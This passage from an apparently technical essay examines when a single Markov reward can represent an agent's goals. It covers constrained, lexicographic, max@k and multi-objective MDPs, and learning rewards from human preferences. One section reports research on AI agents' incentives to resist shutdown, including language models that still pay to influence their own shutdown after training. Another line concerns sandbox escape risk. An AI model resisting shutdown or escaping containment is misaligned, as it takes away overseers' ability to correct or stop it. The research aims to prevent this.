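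An agent with a utility of −(G − 1)², which wants a return G as close to 1 as possible, violates only the fifth axiom. This agent also offsets its first reward, but it satisfies independence. Once the state records the first reward, a Markov reward can represent its preferences exactly.

Memory helps less with the variance penalty. It lets a Markov policy carry out the offsetting rule, and a designer can then write a reward that makes this rule optimal, but that reward is right only for some probabilities. If the first reward is 1 with probability q, always taking 1 scores 1 + q − 4q(1 − q), which exceeds the offsetting rule's score of 1 when q is above three quarters. So after a first reward of 1, the best choice depends on how likely a first reward of 0 had been. A record of what happened doesn't include that probability, so the designer would have to change the reward whenever q crossed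 the threshold. Whether a rational agent may care about the probability of outcomes that didn't occur is a separate dispute.

### Limits on averages

A designer may also want one total to be as large as possible while another stays within a limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives examples such as slowing the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. A constrained MDP has several reward functions. The agent maximises the expected return from one while keeping the expected return from each of the others at or above a given threshold.

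Szepesvári illustrates this with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. The main reward is 1 for moving right and 1 for being on the right. A second reward, whose average must be at least 0, is −1 for moving right and 1 for being on the right. Staying on the left earns 0 of both rewards, and only the next reward counts (γ = 0).

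Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moves right from there, the limited reward averages −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which is too low. If it always stays, it meets the limit and the main reward averages 0.2. The best policy is to move right a quarter of the time. The limited reward then averages 0, and the main reward averages 0.4, twice what any permissible deterministic policy earns. If the agent started on the left only 60% of the time, it should move right two thirds of the time. The best policy on the left therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start on the right, much as the variance penalty made a choice depend on a reward the agent did not receive.

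This problem cannot be reduced to an ordinary MDP by adding the two rewards together with suitable weights. Szepesvári calls the belief that it can the scalarization fallacy. Some deterministic policy is always optimal for a weighted sum, but no deterministic policy is optimal in the example. With equal weights, moving right and staying both earn 0 on the left, so the agent is indifferent between them and has no reason to move exactly a quarter of the time. With any other weights, one of the two actions is strictly better. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is restrictive except in problems without such limits.

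Constrained MDPs are still fairly easy to solve if the agent may randomise. Expected returns depend only on the average number of times the agent takes each action in each state. For any history-dependent policy, some randomised Markov policy has the same averages, so memory adds nothing, and a linear program finds the best averages. With n limits, the agent needs to randomise in at most n states. But randomising may be hard to justify to a customer or an accident investigator, and deciding whether any deterministic Markov policy meets the limits is NP-hard. Szepesvári also describes a way to reuse ordinary methods, in which one process gradually improves the policy for the current weights while a faster one readjusts the weights. Szepesvári takes this as a reason to keep working on single rewards even if the hypothesis is false.

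Bowling and colleagues respond that a constrained objective need not be a goal in their sense, because it can violate the VNM axioms. Their example has four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Main total | Limited total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The limited total must be at least 0 on average, and any lottery that meets this limit is better than any that doesn't. An even chance of RL or RR averages 0.5 on the main total and 0 on the limited one, so it meets the limit. Getting LL for certain does not meet the limit, so it is worse. Suppose each option is mixed equally with RR. The mixture that contains RL averages 0.25 on the main total and 0.5 on the limited one. The mixture that contains LL averages 0.5 on the main total and 0 on the limited one. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one that contains LL is better because its main total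 is higher. This reverses the original ranking, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues also claim that continuity fails, but their example mistakenly treats RR as breaking the limit, although RR has a limited total of 1. Using LL as the outcome that breaks the limit repairs the argument. An even chance of RL or RR is better than an even chance of LR or RR, because both meet the limit and their main totals are 0.5 and 0. Both are better than LL. Continuity requires some mixture of the best lottery with LL to be exactly as good as the middle lottery. But the best lottery only just meets the limit, so any chance of LL pushes the mixture below the limit and makes it worse than the middle lottery. With no chance of LL, the mixture is strictly better than the middle lottery, so no probability makes the two equally good.

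This reply shows precisely which objectives a defender of the reward hypothesis has to exclude, but it doesn't show that those objectives are mistaken. Their appeal seems to me to depend on whether the outcomes being averaged all actually happen. A company with 10,000 delivery robots can count their collisions, and a limit on the average per robot is nearly a limit on the company's total. If the whole fleet counts as the agent, one trajectory includes every robot's deliveries, and an ordinary trajectory utility can penalise a high total. For a robot that makes one trip, the same limit allows a bad outcome because a good one might have happened instead. Someone who objects to that can apply the limit to each trajectory. In the example, a utility equal to the main total when the limited total is at least 0, and −10 otherwise, satisfies all four axioms and makes RR the best trajectory.

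### How often the agent visits each state

General-utility MDPs extend the same idea by letting the objective be any function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the function is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. Other functions can express goals such as having a robot explore its surroundings evenly or match a demonstrator's habits.

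The frequencies can be averages over all possible runs or the actual frequencies in one run. Suppose a robot must enter one of two rooms and can't leave again, and the goal is to divide its time evenly between them. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its average frequencies are even, although in every run it sees only one room. An objective on average frequencies gives this policy the highest possible score. It also violates independence, because the two rooms are equally bad but a mixture of them is better than either. An objective that scores each run and then averages the scores rates the coin toss no higher than always entering the same room. This objective is the expected value of a trajectory utility, so it satisfies the VNM axioms.

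Randomised Markov policies can produce any achievable average frequencies of states and actions, so they do as well as policies with memory when the objective depends only on those averages. When the objective scores each run, the agent may have to remember which states it has visited.

Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, add an attitude to risk to the version that scores each run. In their opening example, a robot should spread its time evenly over three rooms, but trying to enter the third may damage it beyond repair. A risk-seeking robot tries, while a risk-averse one keeps alternating between the two safe rooms. The paper measures risk using the certainty equivalent of the cost under exponential utility. Markov policies suffice for this measure in ordinary MDPs but not, in general, when the cost depends on visit frequencies.

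The agent only needs to keep a running record of its visits, weighted by discounting. Santos and colleagues note that each history has its own record, which limits how much memory this saves. They therefore plan by searching forward from the agent's current position instead of computing a policy for every possible record. In a grid of 100 squares, some of which could trap the agent, they ran the method 128 times at each level of risk aversion. At the lowest level, the average cost was 0.167 and the worst was 0.93. At the highest level, the average rose to 0.30, but the worst fell to 0.48.

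### The best of several attempts

Developers often let a language model attempt a program or a proof several times and count only the best result. In *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) analyse an agent that makes K attempts at a task and maximises the expected value of its highest return.

In one example, an agent has two attempts, and its score is the larger of the two rewards. A safe action yields a reward of ½ 90% of the time and otherwise nothing, while a risky one yields 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. A Markov policy here may depend on which attempt it is, but not on how the previous one went. The best such policy makes one safe attempt and one risky one, for an expected score of 0.5875. An agent that remembers the first result can start with the safe action, then take the risky one if it succeeded and repeat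 the safe one if it failed, which raises the expected score to 0.6075.

That gain is only about 3%, but Poiani and colleagues prove that it can be much larger. For any number of attempts K of two or more, there is a task in which memory improves the result by a factor of at least 1.24, less an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. To act optimally, the agent needs to know only the current state, the step, the attempt number, the best return from earlier attempts and the running total of the current attempt. Finding an exactly optimal policy is still NP-hard, but an algorithm can get within any fixed margin of it in polynomial time. Learning takes about K times as many samples as in an ordinary MDP, because a small chance of a large payoff matters more when there are many attempts, so the agent has to estimate that chance more precisely.

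An agent with this objective satisfies the VNM axioms if a trajectory includes all K attempts, because the highest return is then a utility function over trajectories. If a trajectory is a single attempt, repeated independently, the agent violates the independence axiom. With two attempts, the agent prefers a sure return of ½, which scores 0.5, to a ¼ chance of 1 and otherwise 0, which scores 0.4375. Mixing each option equally with a sure ½ reverses this preference, because the first still scores 0.5 but the second now scores about 0.547.

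### Matching a distribution of returns

A program that learns from a cautious driver should perhaps copy the driver's attitude to risk as well as the average result. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore train a program to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of returns. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in returns that would turn one distribution into the other.

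They prove that in some tasks with only three steps, every Markov policy is at least 0.5 away from the expert. The variance penalty example shows how this can happen. An expert who offsets the first reward always gets a return of 1. A Markov policy's choices can't depend on the first reward, so whatever it does, its return misses 1 by a full unit half the time, which puts it exactly 0.5 away from the expert.

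A policy that depends only on the state, the step and the running total of rewards can exactly match any expert's distribution of returns. For each combination of the three, it takes each action as often as the expert does on average. The expert may have used a much more complicated rule, but matching the distribution of returns doesn't require the rest of the history.

If there are too many possible totals to store, Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a grid. Over H steps with a grid spacing of θ, the distance from the expert's distribution of returns is at most Hθ. For 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a spacing of 0.01, the error is at most 0.2 on a return that can reach 20, and there are about 2,000 totals to store. These guarantees assume that the expert's reward function is known. If it isn't, the learner has to match the expert's distribution of returns for every possible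 reward function.

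## Strict priorities, several objectives and incomparable outcomes

Penalties for variance and limits on averages violate the independence axiom. An agent that keeps independence but gives up continuity or completeness, two other VNM axioms, can also have preferences that no single number per trajectory can represent. Some outcomes can matter infinitely more than others if the agent gives up continuity, and it may have no ranking for some pairs of outcomes if it gives up completeness. In both cases, a list of numbers replaces the single utility, but the agent uses the list differently in each.

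### Utilities compared in order of priority

In the holiday example, continuity meant that some gamble between Paris and the village was exactly as good as Rome. If the village is replaced with dying on the way, a traveller might prefer Paris to Rome but not accept any extra chance of death to go there. They choose Rome if going to Paris carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, or even one in a billion. They choose Paris only when the chance is zero, so no probability makes them indifferent.

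In 1954 Melvin Hausner extended expected utility to preferences that need not satisfy continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues restate his theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be assigned a list of d numbers such that the agent ranks lotteries by comparing their expected lists lexicographically. The agent compares the first entries, moves to the second only if the first are equal, and so on. For the traveller, death could be (−1, 0), Rome (0, 0.7) and Paris (0, 1). Paris with a one-in-a-million chance of death is then (−0.000001, 0.999999), which ranks below Rome because its first entry is lower. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough, and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

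Two such entries cannot be combined into a single real number that preserves their ranking. For every possible first entry x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so the numbers assigned to the two pairs would have an interval between them, and the intervals for different values of x could not overlap. Each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are more values of x than rational numbers. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, shows that a single utility is possible if it may take infinite values. His theorem concerns infinitely good outcomes, and his examples include Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every worldly good.

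### Lexicographic MDPs

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. If preferences satisfy his three axioms and are memoryless, then

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

for every event e and every sequence τ that follows it. Here u and r are lists of d numbers, and Γ(e) is a d × d matrix that replaces the multiplier. With two entries, the equation becomes

u₁(e·τ) = r₁ + g₁ u₁(τ)

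u₂(e·τ) = r₂ + k u₁(τ) + g₂ u₂(τ)

where g₁ and g₂ are positive and k can be any number. (After a terminal event, all three are zero.) The lower-priority entry may depend on the higher-priority one, but not the other way round. The term with k never affects a choice between two futures, because the agent looks at u₂ only when u₁ is the same for both, and then k adds the same amount to each.

The theorem requires a limit on the number of priority levels. Suppose each further repetition of some event is infinitely better than any smaller number of repetitions. Such preferences can satisfy all four axioms, but no finite list represents them.

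The theorem also doesn't specify how many entries a particular goal needs. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore add an axiom, Safety First, about a single disastrous outcome. Under this axiom, adding even the slightest chance of the disaster to a safe lottery makes it worse than every safe lottery. This violates continuity in the same way as the traveller's attitude to death. If continuity still holds among safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. A safe outcome o has utility (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary VNM utility, and the disaster has utility (−1, 0). A lottery that is safe with probability α, and whose safe part has expected utility v, has utility (α − 1, αv). The agent compares the chances of safety first and compares v only if those are equal.

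For sequences, an event e that is neither a disaster nor the end of the process gives

u(e·τ) = ( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ) )

Since 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the future is safe, a reward counts only if no disaster follows it. A disaster after a thousand good steps is therefore exactly as bad as an immediate one, and two disasters are no worse than one. After hitting one pedestrian, a delivery robot with these preferences would have no reason to avoid hitting another. The general theorem allows a more sensible version, in which every collision subtracts 1 from the first entry and the process continues.

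Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the two-number utility with an agent that plans over four steps. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% chance of disaster, and gray states give rewards. From the green state, the left route is safer but the right route gives a larger reward. From the red state, both routes are equally safe and the right one gives a larger reward. Suppose the left routes give a reward of 1 and the right routes give 100, and that going right from green means later leaving a second risky state.

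| Start | Route | Chance of staying safe | Reward if safe | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Left | 0.9 | 1 | (−0.1, 0.9) |
| Green | Right | 0.81 | 100 | (−0.19, 81) |
| Red | Left | 0.9 | 1 | (−0.1, 0.9) |
| Red | Right | 0.9 | 100 | (−0.1, 90) |

The agent goes left from green, because −0.1 is greater than −0.19, and right from red, where the first entries are equal.

An ordinary reward with a penalty for disaster can produce the same choices here if the penalty is above 890. But if the right routes gave a reward of 10,000, the penalty would have to be about 90,000. In any finite, fully known environment, a large enough penalty gives the same best policy. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may then be sufficient, but they argue for two numbers because these can describe the goal without knowledge of the environment.

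Ordinary MDPs have a deterministic Markov policy that is optimal from every starting state, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that finite lexicographic MDPs do too. The agent finds this policy from a Bellman equation, choosing the lexicographically best action in each state. Constrained MDPs aren't guaranteed to have such a policy, which Shakerinava and colleagues attribute to their violating independence as well as continuity. Lexicographic MDPs violate only continuity, so these properties of optimal policies don't depend on continuity.

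The proof assumes that g₁ and g₂ are below 1. In the Safety First model, g₁ is exactly 1 because the agent doesn't discount safety, but the conclusion still holds if later rewards are discounted. The first entry records only losses, so an agent that always takes one of the safest-looking actions ends up at least as safe as it expected.

### When a tiny risk outweighs everything else

One objection to a strict priority is that it lets even a tiny difference in risk outweigh any reward. If going right from green were safe with probability 0.8999999 instead of 0.81, the agent would still go left and give up the reward of 100, or of a billion. Almost everything a robot does carries some risk, and two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the second entry would almost never matter. A delivery robot would probably stay in its depot because going out is riskier.

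Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They mention a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that allows each objective some slack. This makes planning more practical, but ignoring small differences doesn't work as a general rule for comparing pairs. Suppose routes A, B and C are safe with probabilities of 0.990, 0.984 and 0.978 and give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the agent ignores any difference in safety below 0.01. It prefers B to A and C to B because of their higher rewards. But it prefers A to C, because A is safer by 0.012, and this violates transitivity.

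Priorities make more sense when ties are common. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of an agent whose first priority is to reach a goal and whose second is to reach it quickly. If many policies are certain to reach the goal, the agent chooses the fastest of them. Another of their examples is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running it. If many policies carry no risk of escape, an agent that puts staying inside first can still choose among them according to its other aims. A constraint that rules out any risk of escape would select the same policy in that case. If every policy carried some risk, no policy would satisfy the constraint, while the lexicographic agent would take the least risky one.

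### Indifference and having no preference

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory of expected utility that doesn't assume completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas report in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) that Aumann considered all the axioms of expected utility theory inaccurate as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

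Someone who can't choose between becoming a teacher and becoming an engineer may consider the two equally good, or may find them incomparable. Adding a small raise to the teaching job can distinguish these cases. If they were indifferent, they must now prefer teaching, because the job is better than one they considered exactly as good as engineering. If they still can't choose, they were not indifferent.

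Suppose a person judges careers by income and by fulfilment, has no rate of exchange between them, and prefers one career to another only if the first is at least as good on both counts and better on one.

| Career | Income | Fulfilment | Sum | Sum with income counted twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Teacher | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Teacher with a raise | 1.2 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

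Aumann's representation uses a single utility function u. If the person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, and if they are indifferent, the expected utilities are equal, but the converses need not hold. The sum in the table meets these conditions, yet it scores the teacher with a raise above the engineer, although the person can't compare them. Counting income twice gives another valid Aumann utility, which puts the engineer first. An agent that maximises either utility will never choose an option if it prefers another that is available, but nobody can tell from the utilities which pairs it can't compare. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the original theorems, which holds if the preferences are defined by finitely many linear functions or satisfy a stronger form of continuity.

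Recovering the preferences exactly requires a set of utility functions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) proves that, under independence and a suitable continuity condition, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. In the example, the set contains income and fulfilment. McCarthy and colleagues show that a common, weaker continuity condition is enough when there are countably many outcomes, but not in general.

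If each function in the set also satisfies the additivity axiom, each has its own Markov reward. The agent then has several returns, as in a lexicographic MDP, but with no order of priority among them. Each state has a set of values that no achievable alternative beats on every return, rather than a single best value. Planning therefore narrows down the policies but may not select a single one.

### Agents that don't compare trajectories of different lengths

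Incomplete preferences may be useful in a machine. An agent that can achieve more by running for longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Several theorems show that agents will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out that these theorems all assume complete preferences, so they don't cover agents whose preferences are incomplete.

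In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers a trajectory with four coins to one with two if both have the same length, but has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between one short trajectory and each of two long ones, transitivity would make it indifferent between the long ones too, however many coins each contained.

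From POST and some further conditions, Thornley derives a principle called Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent that follows it maximises expected utility but takes no account of how its actions change the chance of each trajectory length. Suppose a robot has an even chance of an early shutdown, and scores 2 if it happens and 10 if it doesn't. It can give up 1 point to cut the chance to 10%. This would raise its expected score from 6 to 8.2, so an ordinary agent would do it. A Neutrality+ agent adds the scores for the two lengths without weighting them by their probabilities. The total is 2 + 10 = 12 if it does nothing and 1 + 9 = 10 if it gives up the point, so it does nothing. Cullen and colleagues compare this to how a person might act if they were certain they couldn't affect when they will die.

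Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents. The agent plays the same small environment many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a number below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, a coin in the third round counts for 0.9 times c/m if the agent chose the same length in both earlier rounds, and for about 1.11 times c/m if it chose the other length twice. Since the agent can't remember which length it has neglected, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can. Training thus uses a single number to produce an agent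 that doesn't rank all trajectories. This is possible because the number depends on a record that the agent can't see.

Cullen and colleagues tested this in grids of up to 25 squares, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They treated a random choice as a lack of preference. On grids not seen in training, the agents scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the learning algorithm, where 1 means choosing evenly between two trajectory lengths. The agents also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that acting randomly kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

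A later account of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds two language models with about eight billion parameters each. The researchers trained them on choices between definite trajectories, then tested them on gambles in which a model could make an early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower score at each trajectory length. Doing so always raised the expected score.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
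| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability of choosing a long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The probability of paying fell well below one half, so the training did more than make the models choose at random. It stayed above one fifth, however, so the training didn't eliminate paying. In control tests, Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which Neutrality+ doesn't require. The models are small, and the prompts give the costs and probabilities explicitly, so the results are little evidence of how a capable agent would behave if it had to discover for itself how to avoid shutdown.

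Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. In a grid game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. With two possible game lengths, the neutral agent loses up to about half the coins, and with more lengths it can lose a larger share.

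Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, but reply that an agent that reliably chose the longer game would be liable to resist shutdown. Thorstad's example also involves no chance. In a realistic environment, nearly every action leaves some probability of each trajectory length, so a Neutrality+ agent would seldom need to choose at random. It would still give up opportunities. For instance, if a flat battery ended the trajectory, a Neutrality+ version of Sutton and Barto's robot wouldn't give up a single can to recharge. Thornley argues that such agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but the researchers have yet to test this. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely capable agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments that they would resist need much more support.

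*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives up continuity and completeness to address the problem of making a robot that is both useful and willing to shut down. If the robot's utility is the sum of a task term and a shutdown term, it can be both only if the shutdown term depends on what the human has told it. The paper uses lexicographic utilities to make the difference between obeying and disobeying infinitely large compared with any gain from the task.

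### Several rewards at once

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent several rewards at each step, such as travel time and fuel for a car, and requires a rule for combining them. Strict priority is one such rule. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies another, in which a policy is acceptable if each of its returns reaches a given threshold.

This can express Alice's task from Abel and colleagues, in which Bob alternates between two states and should choose a different action in each. Miura gives the first action rewards of (0, 0) and the second action rewards of (1, −1), with thresholds of 2 and −8 and a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted number of times Bob takes the second action must then be between 2 and 8. This number is 0 if he never takes it, 10 if he always does, and 4.7 or 5.3 if he takes it in only one state. Exactly the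 two policies Alice wants are therefore acceptable.

Miura proves that, for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, some list of rewards and thresholds separates them from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same discounted state-action frequencies as an unacceptable one. If we plot each policy by these frequencies, no deterministic policy is an average of others with different frequencies, so we can exclude each unacceptable policy with its own reward and threshold. In the worst case this takes one reward per unacceptable policy, so the list may be no shorter than a list of forbidden policies. The thresholds also apply to averages, so if Bob tosses a coin at every step, his expected count of 5 is acceptable, although he will often take the same action in both states.

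A designer who doesn't want to fix a rule in advance can look for all the policies that no other policy beats on every return. In the earlier example of food for two villages, the plan that delivers 1 tonne to each is one of these policies, although no weighted sum would select it. But tossing a coin between the two 4-tonne deliveries gives each village 2 tonnes on average, so a planner who cares only about averages should reject the equal plan. The example counts against weighted sums only if it matters what each village actually receives.

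Silver and colleagues' *Reward is enough* assumes that a single number can specify the goal. The best argument for this is that an agent with several rewards still has to choose how to act. If it can rank all its options, and its rankings satisfy independence and continuity, then by the VNM theorem a single utility function represents its preferences, and extra rewards add nothing to the description of what it wants.

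Keeping objectives separate may still add to what an agent can learn. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and 5 litres of fuel, and another takes 40 minutes and 3 litres. If a litre is worth 4 minutes, the totals are 50 and 52 minutes, so the first route is better. If a litre is worth 6 minutes, the totals are 60 and 58, so the second is better. An agent that learned time and fuel separately can switch routes as soon as the value of a litre changes, but one that learned only the totals has to relearn them.

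Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, they argue that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. In the planning example, for instance, a penalty of 1,000 for disaster keeps the agent on the safer route when the other route offers a reward of 100, but not when it offers 10,000. A designer who relies on a penalty must therefore foresee the largest reward the agent will encounter.

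That is a strong argument against unlimited rewards, but a single-number utility can be bounded. If the utility of every safe trajectory lies between 0 and 1, and a disaster has a utility of −1,000, the agent will never accept an extra risk of more than one in a thousand, whatever the task offers. It will still accept a one-in-a-billion risk for a large enough gain, which a strict priority forbids. Capping the total this way usually requires the state to record how much reward the agent has already received.

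## What people compare when they compare trajectories

The axioms describe preferences that somebody already has. AI developers often learn those preferences by showing people two examples of behaviour, asking which is better, and inferring a reward function from the answers. To do this correctly, they have to know what people were comparing. Someone who watches a robot cross a field might judge where it ended up, how well it chose its route, or how reliable it seems in general.

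### Trajectories, policies and prospects

Suppose the robot can cross the field directly or take a detour worth 8. The direct route passes a swamp, and the robot has a 10% chance of slipping in. A dry crossing is worth 10. In one run, the robot takes the direct route and stays dry. Judged by what happened, this trajectory is better than the detour, since it is worth 10 rather than 8.

If people judge the direct route by what could have happened, their answer depends on how the robot would have fared in the swamp, which the recording doesn't show. If it could have climbed out and finished with 5, the direct route is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 on average. If slipping in would have wrecked it, for a total of −100, the direct route is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 on average.

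Pitis avoids defining preferences over trajectories alone in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* because of this ambiguity. If a judge sometimes compares two trajectories by the quality of their actions and sometimes by their outcomes, the judge can strictly prefer each to the other. This violates asymmetry, the first of Pitis's axioms.

Policies have a different problem, because which one is better can depend on where the agent starts. In a world with two unconnected parts, for example, one policy may do better in the first part and another in the second. Pitis's prospects, which pair a starting state with a policy, avoid both problems, because all the risks still lie ahead and the policy covers what the robot would do in the swamp.

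A defender of preferences over trajectories can reasonably reply that, in the VNM approach, risk belongs to the lottery, not to the trajectories in it. The dry crossing has a utility of 10 and the wreck −100. Before choosing, an agent compares the detour's utility of 8 with the expected utility of attempting the crossing, which is −1. It can therefore consistently rank the dry crossing above the detour and still take the detour.

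This works as long as whoever ranks the trajectories considers only what happened, but a person watching a recording may consider other things too. Prospects don't solve this problem in practice, because they are so hard to compare. Researchers have instead asked people to compare single actions, whole policies, complete trajectories and parts of trajectories.

### From comparisons to rewards

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method that most later work follows. People compare pairs of short clips, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage.

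The program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If G₁ and G₂ are the sums of the rewards in the two clips, the usual rule is the logistic formula

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

which is also known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the first clip has rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and the second has rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the sums are 3 and 2, and the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance. A gap of 2 would raise this to 88%, and equal sums give 50%. Learning runs the formula backwards. If people choose the first clip nine times out of ten, the gap that fits best is about 2.2, and the program adjusts the rewards until the gaps for all the pairs fit the answers as well as possible.

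In the VNM theorem, the strength of a preference comes from the gambles an agent would accept. Here it comes from how consistently people answer, and the two measures can differ. Almost everyone prefers an extra dollar to nothing, so the formula would make the difference in value between them enormous, although few people would risk much for a dollar.

When people compare trajectories without any inconsistency, their answers give only a ranking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. People who always choose the trajectory with the higher reward will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 on average if the prize is 9 and 0.5 if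 it is 11, so the same answers fit two reward functions with opposite best policies.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the formula's result unchanged when two clips have the same length, because the constant changes both sums equally and cancels out. In a maze, the constant can still change the goal from getting out to staying in. Knox and colleagues report a dramatic case of this problem in their experiments.

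Adding up rewards also builds in the additivity axiom. People with the repeat goal value LL and RR at 1 and LR and RL at 0. By the logistic formula, they choose LL over RL 73% of the time, but LR over RR only 27% of the time. The trajectories in each pair differ only in the first move, so a sum of rewards for each move has to predict the same percentage for both pairs. The best fit to both is 50%, and the same is true for pairs that differ only in the second move. The program therefore learns a reward that gives all four trajectories the same total, however many answers it collects.

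Researchers still use the method in much this form. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people for the reasons behind their choices as well as the choices themselves, but it still adds up the predicted rewards for each step and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry model. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing work assumes that people judge a clip only by its undiscounted sum of rewards.

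### Summed reward or regret

A clip usually stops before the task is finished. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that viewers will choose each equally often, but most would presumably prefer the first.

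Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The regret of a step is the value of the state, v(s), minus the value of taking the chosen action and behaving optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the logistic formula uses minus the regret in place of G. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0, while walking away has a regret of 4, because the agent takes two steps and then needs seven more, for a total of 9 instead of 5. The formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

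The table compares three ways of scoring a clip. The last column adds the expected future reward under optimal behaviour to the sum so far.

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret | Summed reward plus expected future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky action that wins 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 |
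| Risky action that loses 10 | −10 | 0.5 | −10 |

To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The subjects learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips on a map of 100 squares. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 subjects.

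Where the clips ended mattered to the subjects. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, they tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's position more. Regret also predicted the answers better overall, with an error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These errors roughly correspond to giving the subjects' actual answers a probability of 57% under regret and 54% under summed reward, so both models left a lot unexplained.

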